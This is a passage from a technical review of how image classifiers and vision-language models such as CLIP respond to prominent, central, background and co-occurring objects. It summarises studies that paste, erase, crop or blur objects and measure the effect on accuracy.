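Across all ten models, the looser test gives 71–79%, well above the 50–59% for the largest object. This is the best support in ReImageNet for the view that models favour what people notice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two tests use different images and an image can have several dominant objects, which makes a match easier.

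The models' scores vary more on the stricter test, from 63% to 82%. With only 323 images, each score could be off by four or five points, but the gap between Gemma 4 and EfficientNetV2 is much too large to be due to chance.

Volkov and colleagues suggest that models trained with language are closer to human judgments of what stands out. GPT-5.4's results fit this. It names a dominant object in 78.1% of the 668 marked images and gives a valid answer on 77.2% of all the multi-label images. Unless the marked images are much easier than the rest, almost all its valid answers on them must be dominant objects. EVA-02 names a dominant object in 76.7% of the marked images but gives a valid answer on 91.1% of all the multi-label images. It appears to name minor objects more often than GPT-5.4, partly because it recognises more of them. The pattern is not consistent, though, because Qwen3-VL, also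 trained with language, does worse than EVA-02 on the stricter test.

### CLIP and the most iconic object

Some researchers regard the preference for one prominent object as a defect. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues argue that CLIP responds to the most "iconic" object in an image and treats the others as its surroundings. They tested CLIP on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with yes/no labels for 80 classes and an average of 2.9 classes present per image.

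Their measure is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, such as "dog", all the images are ranked by the model's score for "dog". For each image that contains a dog, one calculates the share of images up to and including that rank that contain a dog. The average of these shares is the average precision for the class. With three dog photographs at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and their average is 0.87. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all 80 classes.

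CLIP scored 36.9% mAP, against 78.5% for a ResNet-101 fine-tuned on COCO's labels. The comparison favors the ResNet, because CLIP was not trained on COCO. Chen and colleagues therefore also estimate what CLIP would score if it handled several objects normally, based on how often its single top answer is right. They attribute the 29-point shortfall from this "expected" mAP of 65.8% to the iconic-object bias. They also found that CLIP usually responded to about one object per image.

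Part of the shortfall probably comes from applying softmax to CLIP's output to get the scores. Softmax makes the 80 classes share a total probability of 1, which encourages a response to one object at a time. If a photograph shows a bus with a person beside it, and CLIP gives "bus" a probability of 0.95, "person" can get at most 0.05, however clearly CLIP's image encoder represents the person. A blurry photograph of nothing in particular might get 0.1 for "person" and rank higher.

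The size of the shortfall also depends on the version of CLIP. Chen and colleagues built their method on a large version, ResNet-50×64, which scored an mAP of 64.9% on COCO before any adaptation. This is almost exactly the "expected" figure, so 36.9% does not represent CLIP in general.

The ranking of classes is more informative. Buses, trains, airplanes, giraffes and elephants are among the ten that CLIP recognises most easily. The ten hardest include computer mice, toasters, spoons, handbags and toothbrushes, which are small and usually appear with other objects. But the fourth easiest is the baseball bat, a thin object that is nearly always in somebody's hands. Prominence doesn't explain that very well, and CLIP may be relying on the baseball field around the bat.

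Chen and colleagues trace the bias to CLIP's training, which requires the image encoder to summarise a whole picture in a way that matches a caption. Their evidence is heat maps of the regions that contribute to each answer. When a plane, motorcycle or bus fills the image, the map for "person" tends to leave it out and highlight seemingly random places. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" also covers part of the dog. But such maps can be misleading. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) tested three kinds on a different model, Qwen3-VL, and found that they correlated negatively, between −0.24 and −0.34, with the effect of actually removing each object.

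Other studies of CLIP reach a similar conclusion without relying on heat maps. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, built a dataset of images with several objects and found that CLIP's image encoder favours the larger ones. Its text encoder favours whichever object the caption mentions first. Abbasi et al. attribute both preferences to CLIP's training and support this with an analysis of LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images.

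The most prominent thing in a photograph can also be a place. In *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021) had CLIP choose between a one-word label for the scene, such as "road", and one for an object likely to be in it, such as "motorbike". CLIP picked the scene label 63% of the time. In the examples they inspected, it picked the object label when the object was strongly in the foreground and little of the background was visible. For a picture with many people at the front, CLIP gave "person" 96% and "resort" 3%. For one with snowboarders far off, it gave "resort" 99% and "snowboard" 1%. Most people would probably caption both pictures in much the same way.

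### Centre bias in CLIP

Larger objects tend to be nearer the center of photographs, so a preference for large objects can look like a preference for central ones. To measure the effect of position, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, used 418 photographs from an existing dataset, What'sUp, that each show a household object and a piece of furniture. In 105 photographs the object is on a table or chair, which puts it close to the middle of the frame. In the other 313 it is to the left or right of the furniture, or under it.

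For each photograph, the model had to choose the best of four descriptions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both together (the correct answer), or a distractor. All 17 versions of CLIP and related models did worse when the object was off-centre. The drops ranged from 17.5 points for OpenAI's larger CLIP (94.2% to 76.7%) to 56 points for one version of EVA-02 (89.5% to 33.5%). On the off-centre images, eight of the models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing, so they must have favoured a wrong answer, presumably the furniture alone.

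These photographs differ in more than position. A mug on a table is more familiar than a mug on the floor beside one, and people are more likely to mention both mug and table in a caption when the mug is on the table. To isolate the effect of position, Chew and colleagues placed a single small picture on a textured background, either in the middle of a 7×7 grid or in its outer ring, keeping its size the same in both positions. At the smallest size, the average accuracy of four models was 25.5% in the middle and 22.1% at the edge, a gap of only about 3.5 points.

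A small object on its own is only slightly harder for CLIP to recognise at the edge than in the middle. The gaps are large when a piece of furniture is also in the picture. The comparison is rough, because accuracy on the grid is so low that there isn't much room for a gap. But it suggests that the bias comes mostly from competition between objects, in which CLIP picks a more prominent object over one at the edge.

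Chew and colleagues attribute the effect to how CLIP summarises an image. Many versions split the image into patches and compute a vector for each. Another vector, the class token, combines information from the patches to represent the whole image. Attention weights determine how much it draws on each patch, and the team found these weights heavily concentrated on the centre of the image. Other patches still attended to objects near the edge, so information about them seems to get lost when the class token combines the patches.

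They illustrated the loss by rewriting CLIP's final vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few words. For a photograph of a dog and a table, with the dog in the middle, the words with the most weight include "table", "dog" and "puppy". When the dog is at the edge, "table" stays on the list but "dog" and "puppy" drop off.

They tried two remedies, neither of which needs retraining. One uses a separate object detector to draw red boxes around everything it finds, in the hope that CLIP will respond to the marked regions. On What'sUp, this raised off-centre accuracy by 7.7 points on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 40 points to a loss of 10. Average accuracy on the centred objects fell from 70.1% to 63.2%. On the grid, the boxes made results worse.

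The other remedy changes the attention in the last layer. Chew and colleagues set the weight that the class token normally gives itself to zero and scaled up the weights on the patches so that the total was still 1. This raised off-centre accuracy by 8.9 points on average over four models without reducing accuracy on centred objects. The gap between centre and edge shrank much less, from 36.3 to 32.0 points, and on the grid it hardly changed.

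This is unsurprising, since multiplying all the patch weights by the same number doesn't change the weight of the centre relative to the edge. The gain suggests that the class token makes too little use of the patches, but it is weak evidence that attention to the centre causes the bias. Chew and colleagues also found the bias in models that have no class token, so the class token's attention to the centre can't explain every case.

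### Separating importance from size and position

Size and position are only proxies for what a photographer meant to show. When the subject is also the biggest thing in the middle, a model that has learned to use size and position can't be distinguished from one that has learned to recognise subjects. To distinguish them, we need photographs where the subject isn't the largest or most central object. ReImageNet's examples include a hockey puck that is small but dominant, and a doormat and a lens cap that are large but not dominant.

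But the puck, the doormat and the lens cap are each the only object in their image from an ImageNet-1k class. A classifier that names the doormat is right whether or not it is sensitive to dominance, so these images can't test the view. A fair test would need many images with a small dominant object and a large object from another class. Breaking down the 668 marked images by object size would be a good start.

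A small experiment with food suggests that an object's relative size doesn't always affect how well a model identifies it. *World in a Frame* (2025) examined how a vision-language model identified dishes in photographs that contained more than one. In a sample of 100 images, its accuracy barely depended on the relative sizes of the dishes, and flipping the images left to right rarely changed its answers. However, two plates side by side may both be subjects, and the task already limited the model to naming food. The flip also doesn't test for a preference for the centre, because an object in the middle stays there.

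The study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to separating size from importance. It deals with descriptions rather than class labels, but the question of which objects matter is the same. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs of complex scenes, which gave 1,306 altered versions. Then 227 people and 19 vision-language models described the pictures. No person saw more than one version of a scene.

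The more a description changes when an object disappears, the more important the object must have been to it. Wen and colleagues turned each description into a vector and compared the descriptions of the original scene with those of the altered version. An object's score is 1 minus the average similarity between the two sets of descriptions, and the object with the highest score in a scene is the critical one. The models picked the same critical object as people in 57–65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%.

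The models partly succeed at finding the critical object, and not only by picking out what is visually salient. Wen and colleagues ran the same test on two programs trained to pick out the objects that people find salient. These programs found the critical object in at most 48% of scenes, fewer than the weakest of the 19 models did.

The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on prominent objects (those that were large, central or high in contrast) and less on whether a person was in the scene. The lower sensitivity to people could matter for a photograph of a march, where the people are the subject. Among the 19 models, those that were most oversensitive to size also tended to agree least with people on the critical object (a correlation of −0.61). The correlations for position, contrast and the presence of people were weaker and could be due to chance.

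One photograph shows a white bird and a much smaller fishing rod. When the rod was removed, people described the remaining fishing equipment as a pile of trash, so the rod was critical for them. It was not the critical object for any of the 19 models, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the bird. They also mention that a model may infer from the remaining gear that someone has been fishing, or describe a rod that is no longer there. Its description would then change little when the rod was removed, even if the model had correctly identified what the photograph was about.

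## The view that a classifier uses whatever accompanies the label

Prominence helps to predict a photograph's label, but so do many other features. Ducks sit on water, keyboards lie next to mice, and marches take place in streets. On this view, a classifier uses anything that predicts the recorded label, without separating subjects from incidental objects, or even objects from scenery. It relies more on objects, or on prominent objects, only because they usually predict the label well. It would label the photograph of the protest "whippet" if most training photographs with a similar mix of street, crowd and dog had that label.

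This view is plausible because any cue that predicts the label can lower the training loss. There is also a mathematical argument that labels alone can't guarantee that a classifier will learn to tell the object from the things around it, even with many photographs.

### What labels leave undecided

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied models that learn only from whole-image labels but must then mark the pixels of the labelled object. The usual method scores each region by how strongly it suggests the label and keeps those above a threshold. Choe and colleagues asked whether this would work even if the scores were perfect.

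They treat an image as a collection of small patches, each showing one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. The score of a cue is *p*(duck | cue), the probability that the image has the label "duck" given that the patch shows that cue. They prove that a threshold can separate the duck from its surroundings only if

*p*(duck | foreground cue) ≥ *p*(duck | background cue)

for practically every pairing of a foreground cue with a background cue. If water predicts "duck" better than feet do, the condition fails, and any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water.

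Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs labelled "duck" and 900 with other labels, and each photograph consists of 100 patches. Three of the cues might be distributed like this:

| Cue | Patches in "duck" photographs | Patches in other photographs | *p*(duck given the cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's head | 950 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Water | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Webbed feet | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

No threshold keeps the whole duck without the water. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the head but loses the feet, one of 0.6 keeps the head and the water, and one of 0.4 keeps everything.

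The supplement to *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to show where the problem comes from. A cue's score depends on how much more common the cue is in "duck" photographs than in the dataset as a whole:

*p*(duck | cue) = *p*(duck) × *p*(cue | duck) / *p*(cue)

In the example, feet are 5 times as common in "duck" photographs as in the whole dataset, and water is 8 times as common, so feet get only five eighths of water's score. The supplement's explanation, that photographs of ducks contain far more lake than feet, is incomplete. If webbed feet appeared only in "duck" photographs, they would predict the label with certainty, however few of them there were. Their lower score means that they also appear under other labels. Some of those feet will belong to geese and gulls, and others to ducks, because a single-label dataset is bound to include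 some ducks in photographs with a different label. The feet of a duck at the edge of a photograph labelled "boathouse", for example, weaken the association between webbed feet and the label "duck".

Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs. With 100 more pictures of lakes without ducks, each containing 50 patches of water, the score of water would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, and any threshold between 0.40 and 0.50 would then keep the feet and drop the water. More photographs that show ducks' feet would also help. The other solution is for people to mark where the objects are. On ImageNet, a model trained on location annotations for just ten images per class did better than all the label-only methods the team tested, although those methods had used the same annotations to tune their settings.

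The proof applies to methods that score each patch separately. A classifier that processes the whole image can learn that feet are attached to a body and water isn't, and it can get the label right without outlining the duck. But if most photographs of lakes in the training set are labelled "duck", water is good evidence for the label, so training doesn't teach the classifier to ignore it.

### The pickelhaube and the military uniform

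In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images, the recorded label doesn't name the main object. A classifier that always named the main object would get all 650 wrong by the recorded label. Models match the recorded label on these images much more often than a random choice would, so Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the models must be using features that people don't consider salient.

The main example Tsipras and colleagues give is the pickelhaube, the spiked helmet once worn by Prussian soldiers. "Pickelhaube" and "military uniform" are both ImageNet-1k classes. In a portrait of a soldier wearing both, annotators tend to choose the uniform as the main object, but models predict "pickelhaube", which is the recorded label. The researchers suggest the models have learned that photographs labelled "pickelhaube" often show a military uniform, while those labelled "military uniform" seldom show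 a pickelhaube.

In a hypothetical training set, each class has 1,000 photographs. A uniform appears in 800 of the "pickelhaube" photographs, and a pickelhaube appears in 20 of the "military uniform" ones. Of the 820 photographs that show both, 98% have the label "pickelhaube", so a model that detects both objects should answer "pickelhaube", even if the helmet is tiny. This rule works because of how ImageNet's creators searched for images, not because of what the photographer wanted to show. It would fail on the same portraits in an archive that catalogued them by uniform.

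Tsipras and colleagues mention a simpler explanation in their appendix. A spiked helmet is distinctive, so it may be easier for models to recognise than a uniform. Both explanations assume that the model has recognised the helmet, so the example is not evidence that classifiers confuse objects with scenery. It does show that a classifier's answer can depend on something other than how prominent an object is.

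Other results from the same study fit the idea that models learn which object tends to be labeled. For some pairs of classes that often appear together, models have low accuracy on one or both, perhaps because nothing in the images shows which object the search was for. When annotators chose the main object from a shortlist that included the recorded label, their choice matched that label on only about 80% of images. The best model in the study, EfficientNet-B7, had a top-1 accuracy of 84.6% with all 1,000 classes to choose from. Much of the difference must come from dog breeds and other classes that non-experts can't tell apart, but some probably comes from the model having learned which objects ImageNet tends to label.

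This view is so broad that almost any result can be made to fit it. Even a preference for prominent objects can count as support, because prominence predicts the label. A proper test has to break the link between one such feature and the label and see whether accuracy falls.

### Swapping the background

The correlation between an object and its background is the easiest to break. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and fish. They cut the objects out of the test photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. Both sets have rough edges from the pasting, so any difference in accuracy between them should come from the backgrounds alone.

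Five networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the right class. For five networks trained only on the nine broad classes, the difference was 13 to 22 points. Another network was trained on a smaller set of photographs from the same nine classes. For about 35% of the test images, it was right about the original photograph but wrong when the same object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those errors must come from damage done by the pasting rather than from the loss of the original background.

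Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds with the objects removed. These networks were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs made much less use of it, and were right 12–21% of the time when shown only the background.

The study's most quoted figure is that a background could "fool" the classifier on 87.5% of the objects, meaning that at least one background made it answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because an experimenter can try backgrounds until one works. Xiao and colleagues found better evidence of where the reliance comes from when they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was only 15%. The network stopped using the background once the background no longer predicted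 the label.

More accurate networks were better at predicting the class from the background alone, but they were also more robust to misleading backgrounds. One would expect this from a model that has learned many cues and relies on the object when they conflict.

Classifiers rely on backgrounds much more for some classes than for others. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tested photographs of loggerhead turtles by adding random noise to a part of the background identified as a misleading cue. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 97% to 23%, and that of one version of CLIP fell by 54 points. These are extreme cases, and noise can upset a network for reasons unrelated to what it covers. But different models tend to have trouble with the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models by how much their accuracy on each class depended on the usual misleading cues,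 and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that the problem lies mainly in the photographs, as this view would predict.

### CLIP and the polar bear on grass

CLIP recognises animals more reliably in their usual surroundings, even though it learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which might show most animals in most places. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images with birds pasted onto land or water. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds as waterbirds when they were on water but only 70.1% when they were on land.

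In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in real photographs. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and kept only those in which the animal takes up most of the picture. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and, for each animal, compared a background on which CLIP did well with one on which it did badly. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

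| Animal | Easier background | Accuracy | Harder background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

These figures are for the version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues used to choose the backgrounds, so large drops were guaranteed. Results for 20 other versions are better evidence. All of them did worse on the harder photographs, by 9 to 24 points, and larger models generally lost less.

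However, the harder photographs may be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. A flying vulture has its wings spread, while one in a tree is hunched among branches. A dung beetle on someone's hand may be photographed from an unusual angle. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that CLIP models still did worse on the harder photographs after the researchers replaced the background with grey and cropped the image to the animal, so the background did not cause the remaining gap.

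Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how many of the errors are due to the background. Their method groups the patches of an image into regions, blocks CLIP's access to one region at a time, and records how much the match between the image and CLIP's answer weakens. An error counts as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie mainly outside the animal. The version of CLIP they studied got 32.1% of the easier photographs and 46.6% of the harder ones wrong, but the background was responsible for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. Background-driven errors therefore occurred in 2.0% of the easier photographs and 3.4% of the harder ones, which explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

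The true share is probably higher, because the method assigns each error to a single cause. If CLIP gives two similar cats nearly equal scores, most of its evidence will come from the cat, but a bit of savannah could still change the answer. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as an error about the animal.

They also built a test, COVAR, by using image-editing software to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Because the comparison is with the original photographs, the average drop includes the effect of any damage the software did to the objects. But it seems unlikely that this damage would vary so much between classes, so at least part of the drop must be due to the settings.

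The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) gives an example from another collection, NICO, on which CLIP is right 88% of the time. CLIP labels some photographs of a car standing in water "ship". Its evidence for that label comes from the water and sky, whereas its evidence when it correctly chooses "car" comes from the car. The view predicts this kind of mistake, since the photographs contain no ship.

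Researchers disagree about whether CLIP is more or less prone to such mistakes than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found ImageNet models less affected by the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers. The disagreement may come more from the tests than from the models. CounterAnimal consists of photographs chosen because they were difficult for one version of CLIP, and ImageNet models would not have exactly the same weaknesses.

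### Backgrounds that fit more or less well

Studies that swap backgrounds usually compare a suitable background with an unsuitable one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch. They took 1,137 ImageNet photographs, erased the labelled object and used software to fill the hole. Then they pasted in objects from other classes, ranked by how far each class was from that of the erased object. They measured this distance by comparing the weights that a trained classifier holds for each class, so classes with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, count as close. They averaged the distances over ten classifiers.

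All 35 models they tested, including versions of CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the worst-fitting objects than for the best-fitting ones, even after they allowed for the size and position of the pasted object. The distances came from classifiers, which risked circularity, but distances based on separately trained models gave the same pattern. Distances based on word meanings in WordNet did not give that pattern. The effect seems to depend on whether classes look alike to a classifier, which isn't always the same as being related in meaning.

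With a minority of backgrounds, however, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. These were more often places made or used by people, while natural scenes were more likely to interfere. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations about what will be in them. Streets and rooms can contain almost anything, so a street would also be a fairly weak clue to the label of a protest photograph.

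They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. When the object appeared on plain black, plain white or noise, the models' accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photograph. When only the background remained, six representative models still gave the erased object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one.

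In more than one picture in eight, the models named an object that had been removed. They must have used the background, unless the software had left traces of the object behind. The background may have included other objects that pointed to the label, since "background" here means everything except the labelled object. But removing the background lowered the models' accuracy only modestly, while removing the object eliminated nearly all of it, so the models use what accompanies the label but get most of their evidence from the object itself.

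### Cropping away the surroundings

Volkov and colleagues used the boxes in ReImageNet to remove the surroundings in another way. They cropped the validation images to each labelled box, which gave 96,051 crops that cover a third of the original image on average. They also made 38,628 crops by expanding boxes as far as possible without touching any other box. These larger crops keep 82% of the image on average but contain only one labelled object.

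| Model | Whole image | Largest box in each image | All boxes | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv3 (nearest neighbours) | 87.8% | 78.5% | 55.4% | 74.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (VLM) | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 (MLLM) | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

EVA-02 lost 33.5 points when it had to classify every box without its surroundings. Volkov and colleagues describe this as the effect of removing scene context, which would strongly support the view, but cropping also changes how the object itself appears. An object 100 pixels wide has to be enlarged more than fourfold to fill EVA-02's 448-pixel input, which blurs it. It also fills more of the frame than objects in the training photographs usually do. Volkov and colleagues point out that supervised models learn from full images and aren't trained to recognise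 small, tightly cropped objects.

The scoring changes as well. On the whole image, EVA-02's prediction is correct if it matches any labelled object, but on the crops EVA-02 has to classify every labelled object correctly, including those it would not have predicted for the whole image. When only the largest box in each image is used, the drop in accuracy shrinks to 10.8 points.

The expanded crops keep most of the scenery, yet EVA-02 still loses 13.6 points on them, more than it loses on tight crops of the largest objects. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different objects, but missing scenery can hardly be the main reason for the loss. Some of the loss may occur because the expanded crops leave out the other labelled objects, which can help with recognition, as a keyboard does for the computer mouse beside it.

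EVA-02, the supervised model, also loses its advantage over Gemma 4, going from 16 points ahead on whole images to slightly behind on the full set of tight crops. Some of what it learned from ImageNet's training photographs evidently helps only with pictures composed like them. That could include patterns in the dataset, such as which of two objects the label usually names, and a reliance on scenery.

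### When the surroundings are good evidence

Relying on the surroundings is sometimes right. ReImageNet includes two photographs of a white, creamy substance on someone's skin. In one, the person seems to be at a festival, which suggests body paint. In the other, a woman in a bikini is on a beach, so it is probably sunscreen. The annotators used the scene to decide, and a classifier that ignored it would have to guess.

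Some labels describe a scene with nearly nothing in it to separate from the surroundings. A protest, for example, is an event rather than an object one could draw a box around, and people recognise it in a photograph from the crowd, the flags and the placards. In *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier for political scientists that makes these cues explicit. They collected 141,538 images posted on Twitter in ten countries during periods of unrest and had people judge whether each one showed a protest, which about 11% did.

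The classifier works in two stages:

1. A segmentation model finds the objects in the image, outlines them and names them. The larger of the two vocabularies that Scholz and colleagues tried has 1,203 kinds of object. The result is a list of numbers, one for each kind, such as how many there are or how much of the image they cover.
2. A second model, which never sees the image, uses this list to decide whether the image shows a protest. The best version used the total area of each kind of object and a large set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before.

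The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that show protests with the share of protest images that the classifier flags, and has a maximum of 1. The two-stage classifier, which judges each image from a list of objects and their areas without their positions, scored 0.72. This was close to the 0.75 of a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, which could use every pixel. A vision transformer, a more recent type of network, scored 0.82, so the list leaves out some useful information, possibly the arrangement of the objects or things missing from the vocabulary, such as fire and police officers.

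To find out which objects mattered, Scholz and colleagues shuffled the values for one kind of object among the images and measured how far the F1 score fell. Shuffling the area covered by people lowered it by 0.19. The next largest drops were 0.03 for flags, 0.02 for signboards and 0.01 for banners. Jackets and trousers cover a lot of a typical protest image but made little difference, because they add almost no information beyond the area covered by people.

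People recognise protests in photographs by much the same objects as the classifier does. For each of 1,000 of the protest images, a human coder named up to three objects that were most important for recognising it as a protest. The coder most often named people, flags, posters, signboards and banners. The classifier's reliance on accompanying objects is therefore not a shortcut for the label "protest". Placards would be poor evidence for "whippet", though, even if a dataset contained many photographs of whippets at marches. Whether a cue is legitimate depends on what the label means, and a model trained only on labels is not given that meaning.

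Even sensible cues for a protest can differ from country to country. Candles were especially important in the images from Lebanon, where protesters held vigils for a man security forces had shot. Cars mattered in Argentina, where many people protested from their vehicles during the pandemic, and in South Africa, where rioters burned them. A classifier trained only on the images from Lebanon might mistake a candlelit church service for a protest.

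A model like the protest classifier could also learn to ignore an incidental object without any notion of a subject. If dogs are as common in other street photographs as in photographs of protests, they don't help to predict the label, and the decision trees will give them little weight. The whippet would then be incidental only in a statistical sense. But if the same whippet appeared at every march in the training set, the trees would learn to treat it as a sign of protest, just like the flags.

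## What happens when a minor object is added, removed or hidden

The three views predict different results when the whippet is removed from the protest photograph and nothing else changes.

If a classifier names any object it finds, removing the dog changes the label only if the label was "whippet", and the new label will be something else in the picture. The evidence for the placards stays the same. If a classifier picks the most prominent object, adding or removing a small dog at the bottom edge makes no difference, and a dog can displace "placard" only if it is large or central. If a classifier relies on whatever usually accompanies a label, removing the dog can change the scores of objects that were not altered. The score for "placard" might rise because dogs were rare in the training photographs with that label. The classifier might even still output "whippet", because the street and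 a lead in someone's hand are still there.

Erasing a dog from a photograph can change the probability of "placard" without changing the score for "placard". With scores of 3 for "placard" and 2 for "whippet", softmax gives "placard" a probability of 0.73. If erasing the dog lowers the "whippet" score to −2, the probability of "placard" rises to 0.99, although its score is still 3. A good test of the dog's effect therefore compares the scores themselves, or uses a model with a separate yes/no output for each class.

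### Pasting objects into a scene

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some COCO photographs and pasted them into others. They tested detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and name it, whereas a classifier has to choose one object. When they moved an elephant around a living room, a leading detector missed it in many positions and in one called it a chair. With the elephant added, the detector also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and its label for a chair changed to "couch".

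To see how common this was, they took 29 images, moved the pasted object across each in steps of five pixels, and compared the boxes around the original objects with those from the unedited photograph. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below half, treating a lost or renamed object as having no overlap. By this measure, 20.6% of positions were affected. But a pasted object often covers part of another object, making it harder to recognise. Among positions where the pasted object covered none of the objects detected in the unedited photograph, 4.5% were affected.

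That remaining 4.5% is hard to reconcile with the idea that each object is recognised on its own. Some of it may occur only in detectors, which discard a box if it overlaps one with a higher confidence score, so losing one box can bring back another. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such chain reactions explain some of the distant changes. But the chain they describe starts with a partly covered object, so it is a poor explanation when nothing is covered.

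In another test, a detector called a partly visible cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't change the answer, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat corrected it. When the researchers then put random noise outside the box, the answer changed to "dog". Noise is not an object and doesn't usually accompany dogs, so pixels away from an object can evidently change its label even if the model hasn't learned to associate the two.

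An object's position still affects detectors newer than those of 2018. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes, found or missed an inserted object depending on where in the street it was.

### Erasing objects from a scene

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased objects from images and used a neural network to fill the holes with plausible background. They trained a classifier on COCO with a separate yes/no output for each of the 80 classes, so competition between classes through a softmax can't explain their results.

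One test compares edited versions of the same photograph. For a desk with a keyboard and monitors, one version lacks the monitors and another lacks the keyboard. The classifier should score "keyboard" higher in the version that still has the keyboard. In one example, the score was instead 1.99 with the keyboard but no monitors, and 4.67 with the monitors but no keyboard.

The classifier failed this test in 34% of cases. The criterion is strict because a photograph with many objects yields many versions, each with a different accompanying object erased, and one wrong comparison is enough to fail. When Shetty and colleagues averaged the scores over those versions, the failure rate was 24%. For "mouse", the failure rate was over 90% on the strict criterion, although the average precision for that class on ordinary photographs was 0.88. The problem is hard to see in ordinary photographs because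 computer mice nearly always appear with a desk and a monitor. The classifier's reliance on these objects is understandable, since the photographs were only 256 pixels wide, and at that size the desk may indicate a mouse more reliably than the mouse's own pixels do.

The group also tested a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Erasing the cars from a street photograph noticeably changed how well the model marked out the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. Cars are often incidental in such photographs, but the model seems to have used them to tell road from sidewalk. Erasing a plant affected the result for its pot in 50% of cases, often because the model relabelled the pot as a trash can. That isn't necessarily a fault, since an empty pot looks rather like a trash can.

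These results are hard to explain if the model simply finds objects one by one. Prominence doesn't explain them very well either, since the keyboard's score depended on which other objects were present. But the results concern whether a model recognises an object at all, and a single-label classifier may still give the same answer after losing some confidence in a minor object.

### Blurring the faces of incidental people

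Only three of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so the people in many of its photographs are incidental. For privacy reasons, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, located faces with software and had workers correct the results. They found at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17%. Faces appeared in 59% of clothing images and 48% of musical instrument images, but in under 2% of bird images.

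They then trained 15 networks on the original images and again on images with the faces blurred, testing each version on the kind of images it was trained on. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and top-5 accuracy by 0.4. Covering the faces with grey lowered them by 0.9 and 0.7 points. These averages include images without faces. If the entire loss from blurring fell on the 17% of images with faces, top-1 accuracy on those images dropped by about 4 points, which is still modest.

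Blurring faces lowered accuracy most for objects that people hold or wear against the face. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. In these classes, faces cover between a quarter and a third of the object's bounding box, so the blur obscures the object as well as its surroundings.

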